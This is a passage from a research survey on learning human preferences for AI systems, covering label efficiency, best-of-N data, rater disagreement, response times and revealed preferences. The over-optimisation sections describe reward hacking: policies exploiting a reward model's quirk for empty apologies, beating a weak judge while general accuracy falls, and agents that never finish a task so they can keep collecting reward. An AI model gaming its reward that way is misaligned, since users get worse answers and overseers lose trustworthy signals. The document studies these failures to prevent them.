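Choosing the most uncertain pair produced a worse policy than choosing at random, but about as good a reward model. The difference between the reward models was below 0.02, which Melikidze and colleagues treat as noise. Pairs with large gaps in quality worked well for training both, and 5,000 to 10,000 of them produced a better policy than 60,000 random pairs.

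This result probably conflicts with Google DeepMind's because DPO trains the policy on the same pairs that people label. If two answers are almost equally good, the policy gains little from imitating the preferred one, however uncertain the label was beforehand. With a separate reward model, a developer can collect labels for the uncertain pairs and then train the policy on other pairs that differ clearly, which is roughly what Asghari and colleagues did. They also tried training without a reward model and found that it wasn't competitive.

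### The thousandfold projection

The most striking number in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted this curve to the win rate w after n labels:

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here a and b are constants fitted separately for each algorithm. If both curves continue, the new algorithm with 1 million labels will match offline training with 1 billion. Nobody has run either experiment, and the prediction requires the offline curve to hold for 5,000 times as many labels as were used to fit it.

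The projection is also very sensitive to b. For the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the new algorithm as for offline training. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold. The formula also assumes that the win rate can approach 100%. If the best possible answers beat the original model's by only 3 units of reward, a Bradley-Terry rater would prefer them just 95% of the time, and both curves would flatten below that.

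Even the measured tenfold saving depends on a simulated rater that fits the learner's assumptions unusually well. The rater follows the Bradley-Terry model by construction, and the learner assumes exactly this model, so there is none of the misspecification that can reverse an inferred preference. There is also only one rater, with fixed preferences, so the experiments don't test disagreement between raters or preferences that change. Asghari and colleagues argue that using a rater much larger than the learner makes the results more likely to carry over to people. The larger rater does make the reward function hard to learn, but the learner's rule for turning rewards into choices is still exactly right. The same rater also determines the final win rate, so a policy gets full credit for exploiting a quirk of the Gemini-based reward model.

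### Two and a half kilobytes

A comparison can carry at most one bit, so 20,000 labels can carry at most 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes, about the size of a 400-word plain text file. At 16 bits per parameter, the model itself takes up 18 gigabytes, about 7 million times as much. The count leaves out the rater's judgements on another 1,000 prompts, which guided the choice of training settings. Still, 2.5 kilobytes is too little to specify how to answer questions about everything from mathematics to summarising, so the labels must mostly have selected among things the model could already do.

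On this reading, pretraining provides concepts such as "correct", "clear" and "polite", and feedback determines how much each one matters. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) offers some support. Fifty people each compared answers to 20 questions and gave their reasons, and 21 categories covered more than 90% of those reasons. Specifying a weight for each category to one part in a hundred takes only about 140 bits, if the learner can already recognise each quality in an answer.

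The last row of Melikidze and colleagues' table is stronger evidence, because the policy improved more than with any of the rules that used a judge. Nobody judged the pairs in that row, and the developer made only one assumption for the whole dataset, that a model with 32 billion parameters writes better answers than one with 0.6 billion. Oh and colleagues likewise suggest that random pairs were enough in their experiments because of strong pretraining, and that feedback mainly changed the style of the answers.

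But this reading fails for reward models. In the same row, the unjudged pairs were much worse training data for a reward model than random pairs with labels. Evidently, a model needed very little information about preferences to give better answers, but more to predict which of two answers a judge would prefer. Even with well-chosen pairs, Melikidze and colleagues needed about 40,000 labels before their reward models matched those trained on the full set without active selection. Google DeepMind's win rates also kept rising well past 20,000 labels, so the first 2.5 kilobytes didn't contain all the useful information.

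Counting bits can't show how much each source contributes, because a single bit can distinguish a reward function from its exact opposite. Pretraining text also includes people's arguments, complaints, reviews and advice, and fine-tuning adds answers for the model to imitate. The experiments therefore measure how many labels a learner needs after it has learned from a vast amount of other human behaviour. They provide little evidence about people whose tastes are unusual or whose communities have written little for a model to read.

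### What earlier work found about more data

The weak returns in *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) came mainly from training the policy on more prompts, though Asghari and colleagues cite the study as evidence that RLHF gains little from more preference data. Hou and colleagues kept the reward model fixed and trained the policy on more than 200,000 prompts. Performance rose quickly and then levelled off, even though the reward model's scores kept climbing. Adding prompts in this way gives the policy no new information about what people want.

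Hou and colleagues found that the reward model kept improving as they gave it more data. They tested this on mathematics, with up to 11,000 questions and 40 solutions to each, and adding questions helped more than adding solutions. The labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so the results may not hold for matters of taste.

They also found that larger policies gained less from the same reward model. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. Perhaps the larger policy had already learned most of what it could from RLHF, or perhaps the reward model could no longer distinguish its good answers from its very good ones. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that more data reduced performance in one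 case, when the share of newly collected training data rose from 10% to 20% or 50%. The paper attributes this to a shortage of good prompts.

### Choosing the best of several answers

A rater can also give more information per label by choosing from a longer list. In *best-of-N preference data*, the rater picks the best of N answers, and the dataset pairs the winner with one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) tested this in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, using prompts from a public dataset and an existing reward model as the rater. A learner trained on 2,048 labels at N = 16 was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 labels at N = 2.

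Both datasets carry at most 8,192 bits, because a choice from 16 answers carries at most 4 bits and there are 2,048 of them, while each of the 8,192 choices between two answers carries at most 1. But the dataset with N = 16 needs twice as many answers from the model, and each label takes the rater more work. Finding the best of 16 answers with a knockout tournament takes 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues say it takes at most log₂ N comparisons, but that is the number of rounds. If a person compared the answers in pairs, 2,048 labels would take 30,720 comparisons. Collecting fewer labels therefore reduces the rater's total work only if people can pick a favourite from a list quickly, as they might with images.

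Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful. When N is large, the winners are nearly always excellent, so the training data rarely includes a comparison between a poor answer and a mediocre one. In a test with synthetic data and 131,072 labels, N = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8. With real prompts, small N caught up with large N as the number of labels grew but didn't surpass it.

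They also work out which reward function this method learns. They assume that the rater never errs, and simplify by drawing the rejected answer independently of the winner. When no single answer is very common, the learned reward of an answer y is approximately

$$\hat r(y) = (N-1)\,\ln F(y) + \text{constant}$$

where F(y) is the share of the model's answers that are no better than y. Take one answer that beats 90% of the model's output and another that beats 45%. Their learned rewards differ by 0.69 when N = 2 and by 10.4 when N = 16, whether the first answer is slightly better or saves someone's life. The learner recovers the order of the answers, but the size of each gap depends on N and on how many of the model's answers fall in between. An assistant that used these numbers to weigh a risky option against a safe one could easily go wrong.

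Developers can use the same effect to influence which differences between answers the reward model learns to detect. On a safety dataset, adding more low-scoring answers to the candidates made the reward model better at telling harmful answers from acceptable ones. Adding more high-scoring answers made it much worse at this.

### Optimising beyond what the labels support

A policy can score increasingly high on a reward model while its answers get worse, which researchers call *over-optimisation*. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is an empty apology with a top score. If a system writes 16 answers and delivers the one with the highest score, users will get an empty apology 1.6% of the time, rising to 98% if it writes 4,096 answers.

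Researchers usually measure how hard a system optimises by the *KL divergence* K, which describes how far its answers have moved from those of the original model. Choosing the best of N answers gives K = ln N − (N − 1)/N, or 1.8 for 16 answers and 7.3 for 4,096. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that the true reward first rises in proportion to √K, then levels off or falls.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the number of comparisons M to this law. They found that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

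$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

M limits the reward a learner can reach, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and even a perfect learner can only pick the best of them. If rewards follow a bell curve, the best of 1,200 answers is at most about 3.8 standard deviations above average, and the best of 600,000 at most about 5.2. Collecting 500 times as many comparisons therefore raises this limit by only 37%.

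To test the law, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons rated by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The square-root law fitted the peak true reward very well, even when random errors changed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about as well. Under both formulas, each tenfold increase in labels raised the peak true reward only modestly.

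The theory behind the law is less convincing than its fit to the data. It assumes that knowing the reward of one answer doesn't help predict the reward of another, but developers train reward models to generalise to new answers. A learner that knew a person's weights on ten features could score answers that nobody had compared. The tests also used comparisons collected in advance, so the law may not apply to a system that chooses its questions as it learns.

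In practice, K should grow in proportion to log M, so ten times as many labels justify choosing from at most about ten times as many answers. Optimising less than this wastes some of the labels, and optimising more is likely to lead to answers like the empty apology.

Over-optimisation was severe in some of Oh and colleagues' experiments in 2026. Policies trained with a weak judge often beat the original model more than 90% of the time according to that judge, while their accuracy on general benchmarks dropped by more than 10%. Selecting pairs did help in one respect, because the smallest Gemma model sometimes collapsed when trained on random pairs but kept its abilities when trained on selected ones.

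Larger reward models can also help. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarises earlier findings that they lead to higher true reward, and that the size of the policy makes little difference. Another remedy is to keep collecting feedback, since a rater who sees many empty apologies can vote against them. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

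### Asking in words

An answer in words can provide more than one bit. Suppose one of the 624 simulated travellers tells her assistant, "I only care about price, the cheaper the better." Only two candidates fit this, one with a weight of −0.5 on cost and one with a weight of −1, both with zero for everything else. Her sentence provides 8.3 bits, which is more than she could provide by choosing among three flights five times. The assistant has to interpret the sentence correctly and treat it as true, and the ability to interpret it again comes from pretraining.

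Language models have to learn which questions bring out such answers. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) start with a complete user profile. They generate questions whose answers are in the profile, then remove those answers step by step until little of the profile is left. A model learns to reverse this process by asking for the missing information. They report that the model became significantly better at bringing out users' preferences and at asking "funnel" questions, which move from the general to the specific.

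*CLAIM* (2026) instead estimates how useful each question would be before asking it. For each candidate, the method simulates a user's reply, has several language models answer the original request using that reply, and groups their answers by meaning. It then picks the question that most reduces the entropy of these groups. A question about a traveller's budget scores well if the models would recommend very different trips without the reply and similar ones with it. But if real users tend to say "it depends" where the simulated user gives a clear answer, the question will be less useful than the method predicts.

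Some systems also have to plan a series of questions. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) simulates how a model's preferences for certain kinds of information shape such a series. The simulation deliberately leaves out the wording of the questions and the users' replies, so it can't measure how much people reveal in their own words.

Real users don't always want to be asked questions. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) showed people in the United States a user's message with three possible responses: a direct answer, an ordinary follow-up question, and a question meant to stimulate curiosity. They often preferred the direct answer, although the question meant to stimulate curiosity more often made them want to keep thinking about the topic. They were most open to questions when the user wanted advice about a dilemma or help with creative work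 or research.

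## Studies of how reliable and stable people's answers are

Real raters, unlike the simulated rater in the Google DeepMind experiments, misread answers, disagree with each other and change their minds. Researchers usually measure this by showing several people the same pair of answers and counting how often two of them pick the same answer.

### From agreement to bits

That count understates how often people are right. Suppose one answer is better, and two raters each pick it with probability p, independently of each other. They agree if both are right or both are wrong:

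$$\text{agreement} = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If two answers to the same question agree 73% of the time, the probability p that each is correct is about 84%. By the formula for a noisy comparison, each answer provides 0.36 bits of information. Someone who mistook the 73% agreement rate for accuracy would calculate 0.16 bits and expect to need more than twice as many answers.

| How often two raters agree | How often each is right | Bits per answer | Bits if one mistakes agreement for accuracy |
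|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 73% | 84% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 80% | 89% | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.70 | 0.53 |

Even experts agree only moderately. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 people with at least a master's degree compare long research reports written by language models. Three of them judged each of 5,651 pairs, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, which converts to 83% accuracy and 0.34 bits per answer. The pairs were hard to judge because the researchers had kept only the two best reports on each question. Measured by κ (kappa), where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.428 overall. It ranged from 0.348 for the arts to 0.503 for law, or from about 0.27 to 0.40 bits per answer.

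The 71.4% that Lv and colleagues call a practical upper limit on how well any model can predict these labels may be too low. If it is correct, their own model, at 65.7%, is close to the best possible. The label for each pair is the majority vote of three experts. If each expert is right 83% of the time, the majority is right 92% of the time, so a model that always recognised the better report would score 92%. The limit would be 71.4% if the experts always agreed on 43% of the pairs and guessed at random on the rest. Three votes per pair aren't enough to tell which case is true, because both would produce the same share of unanimous votes.

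Published agreement can also be far too high when researchers remove disagreements before calculating it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected judgements on 40,476 pairs of answers from more than 6,400 people and reports a κ of 0.890, weighted to penalise large disagreements more. Three to five people judged each pair, but before calculating κ, the researchers kept only the three judgements that agreed most and dropped pairs where even those differed widely. If five people chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three would always agree. An earlier dataset in the same series had a κ of 0.878 after similar filtering, but *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found a κ of 0.389 when it kept everyone's separate scores for the answers.

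The conversion to bits fails when raters want different things. Suppose raters never make mistakes, but 84% of people want detailed responses and 16% want short ones. Two raters picked at random again agree 73% of the time. If the learner starts with no idea which kind is more popular, each rater's answer still gives 0.36 bits about what most people want, but it gives a full bit about what that rater wants. More answers from other people make the majority's preference clearer, but an AI that follows the majority will still give the 16% responses that are too long for them.

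Raters can also agree because they make the same mistake. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples, while language models acting as raters agreed more than 90% of the time. The models weren't necessarily more accurate, since models trained on similar text may share the same quirks. The formula also can't rule out that raters are usually wrong, because a p of 16% gives the same 73% agreement as a p of 84%.

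### Slips, unclear questions and differing values

A learner can average out slips by collecting more answers. If the question was unclear, more answers don't help, and someone has to rewrite the question or find out what the user meant. If people's values differ, a developer has to give different people different answers or decide whose preferences count.

To find out how common each cause is, Zhang and colleagues read pairs on which raters had disagreed. The pairs came from MultiPref, which has four raters for each of 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five for each of 12,000. Raters disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting cases where everyone saw at most a slight difference. The disagreement on a single pair could have several causes.

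| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer, which raters may miss or weigh differently | 14% | 24% |

The request "Pretend you are a postgresql server", for example, is unclear. One model responded by describing itself as a database, while the other displayed a command prompt. Raters in MultiPref also often disagreed about whether and how a model should refuse a request.

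These figures suggest that carelessness doesn't cause most disagreement. But the researchers inferred the causes from the texts instead of asking the raters. A rater who picked the short answer, for example, may always prefer short answers or may have been in a hurry that day. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other when classifying the causes (κ of about 0.6).

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that one-off choices from anonymous raters can't show why the choices differ. Suppose the choices between a long and a short answer split 50 to 50. The data would be the same whether everyone chose at random, half the raters always wanted the long answer, or nobody cared but the form required a choice.

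Asking the same people the same question again separates lasting differences between them from random choices. If half the raters choose the long answer 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time, two different raters disagree 50% of the time, but one rater asked twice disagrees with herself only 18% of the time. If everyone chose at random, both figures would be 50%. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between the two figures measures exactly how much raters' lasting tendencies vary. Adding a "no preference" button then shows how many people didn't really want either answer.

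They tested the method only on synthetic data, and it assumes that the second answer is a fresh judgement. If people remember and repeat their first answers, the method will overestimate the lasting differences. It also needs a lot of data. The guarantee requires about 15,000 repeated pairs to place one question on the correct side of a threshold when the true value is 0.1 away from it on a scale from 0 to 1. Developers would therefore have to pool many questions.

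Researchers can also have the same people judge many items, then statistically separate the sources of variation in their answers. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates four sources and finds all of them in real labelling data: ambiguous items, raters who are generally strict or lenient, raters who interpret the task differently, and momentary noise. It is reasonable to look for one right answer if most of the variation comes from the items, but if most comes from the raters, the learner needs to model them individually.

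Differing values can also go unnoticed when the answers people choose between are too alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) argues that language models' default answers are so similar that choices between them reveal little about what different people want. The answers in its dataset are more varied by design, and at least ten people judged each of the 2,582 prompts.

### Asking the same person twice

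An AI can't learn a stable preference from people whose answers change completely from week to week. In a small test reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten people returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. If every choice had the same, independent chance of being right, that chance was 80%, and each choice gave 0.28 bits of information.

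This rate is well above chance, but far from stable for questions about people's own lives. Some of the changes may be small, because participants could also say the two answers were about the same. With only ten people, the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for repeated judgements in existing data from people who had scored material on a 100-point scale. In the PRISM dataset, they found 683 cases in which a rater had scored two very similar items. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these cases. One person scored a model's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

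The researchers examined 44 cases in which people answered identical items inconsistently. They classified 25 as *non-attitudes*, meaning answers from people with no real opinion, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. Since they had selected these cases for being inconsistent, the figures don't show how common either kind is among ordinary answers. The scale may also contribute to the inconsistency, because someone can be sure that a greeting is fine without knowing whether "fine" means 50 or 100.

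In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various requests were. For three pairs of differently worded requests that the researchers considered equivalent, the two scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of judgements. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request. But for four pairs in which one request was clearly worse, raters scored the less harmful request more than 15 points higher in only 8% of judgements. People's sense of which request was worse thus seems more stable than their scores.

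A learner can treat some inconsistency as information. If someone picks an answer in 75% of the situations where it appears, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that she may have a weak preference for it. Wording effects are harder to interpret. In an experiment they cite, people chose differently when a treatment had a "90% survival rate" than when it had a "10% mortality rate". A learner with a million answers to the first wording will become very confident about a preference that the second wording would have reversed. As with Nora's desserts, the choices alone don't show which version reflects what people want.

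Dropping inconsistent raters may not help either. In PluriHarms, doing so changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests, because the more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the results more lenient. But a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so dropping inconsistent raters may just favour severe ones.

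The order of the answers seems to matter less, at least on average. In Wang and colleagues' data, raters compared two answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The average score was −0.003, so raters as a group didn't favour either position. Some raters could still favour the first answer and others the second, with the two biases cancelling out in the average.

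### Judging the reward or the decision

People may consistently answer a different question from the one a learning method assumes they are answering. When people compare clips of behaviour, most methods assume that people add up the reward in each clip. In *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*, a talk about work with several colleagues, Knox compares this assumption with the idea that people judge how good the decisions were.

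Suppose a courier loses 1 point for every step until she reaches a door ten steps away. In one clip she takes three steps towards the door, and in another she takes three steps away from it. Both clips earn −3, so someone who adds up rewards would be indifferent between them. Now include the best that she can still achieve afterwards:

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\text{reward in the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

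V* is the total reward from a state if she acts optimally from then on. The first clip ends seven steps from the door, so its regret is −10 − (−3 − 7) = 0. The second ends 13 steps away, so its regret is −10 − (−3 − 13) = 6. When outcomes depend on chance, the regret model uses expected results, so a foolish bet that wins still counts as a bad decision.

Knox and his colleagues collected human preferences between clips from a delivery game and fitted both models to 1,812 of them. The regret model predicted held-out preferences better, and the reward functions learned with it led to better behaviour. The evidence comes from one simple game, and the researchers set its rewards themselves. The regret model is harder to use, because the learner has to work out the best plan for every reward function it considers.

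If people judge decisions but the learner assumes that they add up rewards, it learns the *advantage function*, which measures how much worse each action is than the best one available, and mistakes it for the reward. For the woman with the lake cabin who enjoys being there (R1), the learned "rewards" would be:

| What she does this week | True reward | What the learner infers |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the city | 0 | −0.9 |
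| Goes from the city to the lake | 0 | 0 |
| Stays at the lake | 1 | 0 |
| Goes from the lake to the city | 0 | −1.9 |

The right-hand column is a potential-shaped version of the true reward, so the best plan is still to go to the lake and stay. But the rewards no longer reflect her enjoyment of the lake. A year at the lake scores 0, and so does a year of setting out on a blocked road and turning back every week. An assistant with these rewards would have no reason to choose an open road over a blocked one.

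In practice, learning from comparisons can also add a constant to every reward. If the constant is positive and the task ends when the agent reaches its goal, the agent can get more reward by never finishing. Adding clips of what happens after the end, where the reward is 0, reduced this problem in 30 small grid worlds.

Knox thinks RLHF for language models already works as if people judged decisions. Developers train a model to maximise the score of its next reply, ignoring the rest of the conversation. This makes sense if raters have already considered where the reply leads, but it would be odd if the score measured only immediate reward.

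### Hesitation and strength of preference

How long someone takes to choose can show how strongly she prefers one option. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the example of a shopper who quickly skips a product she strongly dislikes. In the usual model from psychology, called *drift-diffusion*, evidence for the two options accumulates randomly until it reaches a threshold for one of them. A larger difference in reward makes it drift faster towards the better option. With the thresholds used in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, and the average times are as follows:

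| Difference in reward | Chance of picking the better option | Average time, compared with a toss-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 88% | 76% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 39% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 20% |

Choices alone hardly distinguish a difference in value of 5 between two options from a difference of 10, but people take only half as long to decide when the difference is 10. Response times therefore help most when one option is much better than the other, since choices are least informative there. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits* reports significantly better estimates of people's preferences from choices and response times together than from choices alone. *In-Context Reward Adaptation* proves that a model can't always adapt to a new kind of rater from a few choices, but can if it is also given response times. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) extends the method to complex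 reward functions and shows that small errors in the model of response times don't bias the learned reward.

These results assume that response time reflects how long the decision itself takes. Someone comparing two long reports spends most of the time reading, and a phone call in the middle would make the choice look difficult.

A developer can also ask people how much better one answer is than the other. In the test with ten returning participants, people repeated 74% of their 46 "much better" choices and 59% of their 29 "slightly better" ones, which convert to 0.38 and 0.13 bits per choice. With so few choices, the difference could be chance. Even if it is real, knowing the stated strength raises the average information about which answer is better only from 0.278 to 0.282 bits. Its main use is to show how large the gap between the answers is, which response times also show.

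People use such scales differently. In Wang and colleagues' dataset, raters hired by one company mostly called one answer "better", while those hired by another mostly gave ratings close to a tie. The researchers suspect that the first company had trained its raters to give stronger judgements, although the second group's questions may also have been easier.

### How people experience giving feedback

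Counting bits per answer ignores how much effort each answer takes. In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) had 144 people give four kinds of feedback, half of them on a simulated moon lander and half on captions for photographs. They showed the right behaviour (by flying the lander or typing a caption), gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, chose the better of two options, or marked the part of a flight or picture that best justified a good judgement.

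Marking the best part was the least popular kind of feedback in both tasks. Participants found it the most frustrating and mentally demanding, and it took the longest. Flying the lander was easier than expected. It took participants less time than comparing two flights, even though demonstrations usually carry more information, and they were more confident in the result. They ranked demonstrations first for the lander but only third for captions, where they liked the thumbs-up best.

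But the measurements of effort conflict. Participants also had to press a key whenever a circle turned pink, since slow reactions suggest that the main task is taking up their attention. In the caption task, they reacted fastest while marking the best part, which they rated the hardest. Koppol and colleagues suggest that the longer task may have given participants more time to watch the circle. The researchers didn't measure whether easier feedback was also more accurate, and each participant answered only five questions of each kind.

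### Ten bits a second

The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), they put sensory input at about a billion bits per second. If 10 bits per second limited everything a person could convey, it might seem to limit value learning too.

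The estimate counts only choices that change the result of a task, such as which key a typist presses, but not how hard she presses it. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains the estimate with typing, where the rate is characters per second multiplied by the entropy of each character. Someone who types ten characters per second, each worth about 1 bit to a reader who knows the text so far, produces 10 bits per second.

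The figure is contested, and other measurements give higher rates. *Where Should Language Sit* cites 39 bits per second for speech across 17 languages and 28 to 45 for reading. Part of the difference depends on what the listener already knows, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the speaker. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) used a language model to predict each word of English conversations from the words before it, and found only 13 bits per second. *More Electrodes* adds that the existing estimates come from people using their natural bodies in fixed tasks, so they may not apply to other ways of communicating.

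Even if the figure of 10 bits per second is right, it doesn't set a useful limit on learning what people want. At that rate, someone could in principle convey the 66 bits of Tomas's preferences about flats in about seven seconds. The main limit is that most behaviour reveals little about preferences. If an expert takes ten minutes to compare two of Lv and colleagues' reports, the 0.34 bits from her comparison amount to about 0.0006 bits per second, nearly 18,000 times below the estimated capacity. She may also write an email that contains thousands of bits but reveals nothing new about what she wants.

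The estimate can also leave out useful evidence. A pause before a choice can show how strongly someone prefers the option they pick, but it doesn't count as task information because it doesn't change which option they pick. A learner can also combine years of behaviour from millions of people, so the rate at which one person acts doesn't limit what the learner can find out about the preferences those people share.

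## What recorded behaviour in markets and online services reveals about preferences

Businesses record far more behaviour than researchers could collect in experiments. Bus companies log their repairs, for example, and social networks store their users' clicks. The choices in these records had real consequences, but nobody arranged the options to learn about preferences, so analysts have to make assumptions where an experimenter would change the options.

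### Bus engines, tennis serves and car taxes

John Rust's 1987 study of bus-engine replacement is the classic example in economics. Harold Zurcher managed maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided each month whether to replace a bus's engine. A new engine is expensive, but an old one costs more to run and may break down on the road. Rust assumed that Zurcher weighed present costs against future ones, and estimated the costs that best explained when he replaced engines.

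Rust and Pranjal Rawat set out the assumptions behind such estimates in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A manager may replace one engine and keep another with the same mileage, perhaps because he heard an odd noise. In the economists' derivation of the Boltzmann formula, such differences come from random influences that the analyst can't see. The derivation assumes that these influences follow one particular distribution and are unrelated from one month to the next, though an engine that makes an odd noise in March will probably still make it in April. Rawat and Rust call both assumptions restrictive and explain that they make the calculations much easier.

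Analysts also tend to fix the person's patience in advance and to assume *rational expectations*, which means that the person's beliefs match the true probabilities. Suppose that running an engine for one more month saves $100 and carries a 2% risk of a breakdown. If the manager finds replacing and waiting equally good, the analyst concludes that a breakdown costs him $5,000, since 2% of $5,000 is $100. But the repair log would be the same if the manager believed that the risk was 4% and a breakdown cost him only $2,500.

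If the analyst knows the reward, the same method can reveal beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues. The state is the score within the game, the action is the direction of the serve, and the reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. If the server's beliefs have a fairly simple form, her choices show how she thinks each direction affects her chances of winning. If she serves wide more often than the statistics justify, the analyst infers that she overrates wide serves. An analyst who instead assumed rational expectations and inferred the reward would conclude that she enjoys serving wide. The first explanation is more plausible because the rules of tennis define winning, although she may also be protecting a sore shoulder. Few activities outside sport have rules that define the reward.

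Analysts can check some of their predictions against behaviour. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues inferred the route preferences of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths in trips they had left out of the training data. Barnes and colleagues (2024) learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published application of inverse reinforcement learning than the Google Maps study.

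Success at predicting trips of the same kind is weak evidence that the inferred reward function is correct. Suppose a driver turns left at a junction 80% of the time and right otherwise. An analyst could set the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability, which gives −0.22 for left and −1.61 for right. Rawat and Rust point out that this trivial reward fits any observed behaviour perfectly. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that it even gives the correct difference in value between two policies while the roads stay the same. But it also predicts that the driver will keep turning left 80% of the time after a bridge further along the road on the left has closed.

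Economists often want this kind of prediction about new circumstances. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied little. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated Danish buyers' preferences for cars under this tax, then simulated other rates. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol made most citizens better off, raised more revenue and reduced carbon emissions. Denmark has not made a similar change before, so only a reform could test this prediction directly. Analysts can work out which predictions hold under every reward function that fits the data, but the rest depend on their assumptions.

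### What people click on and what they say they want

Social networks usually treat engagement as evidence of preference. In April 2023, for example, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. But people also reply to tweets that make them angry, so a reply isn't always a sign that they wanted to see the tweet.

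Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested the assumption with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, using a browser extension to collect the first set. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked about each tweet, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it. The recent tweets served as a baseline that already reflected the user's choices of whom to follow.

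Overall, users liked the algorithm's tweets slightly better than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. The algorithm also chose tweets that expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this algorithm than without it. The algorithm therefore increased time on the site while choosing political tweets that users said they liked slightly less.

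The researchers then simulated a timeline of the ten tweets each user said they wanted most. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but the tweets it left out were mainly those from the other political side and those attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Asking people what they want thus removed some of the hostility, but it may also show them fewer views they disagree with. Milli and colleagues warn that they had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, and that people might welcome civil tweets from opponents if there were more.

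The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating many tweets may have tired them. The study does not prove that stated preferences are the true ones. Trusting a considered answer over an impulsive click requires the same kind of normative assumption as trusting a dieter's choice of restaurant over her choice of dessert.

### Using one clear signal to interpret the others

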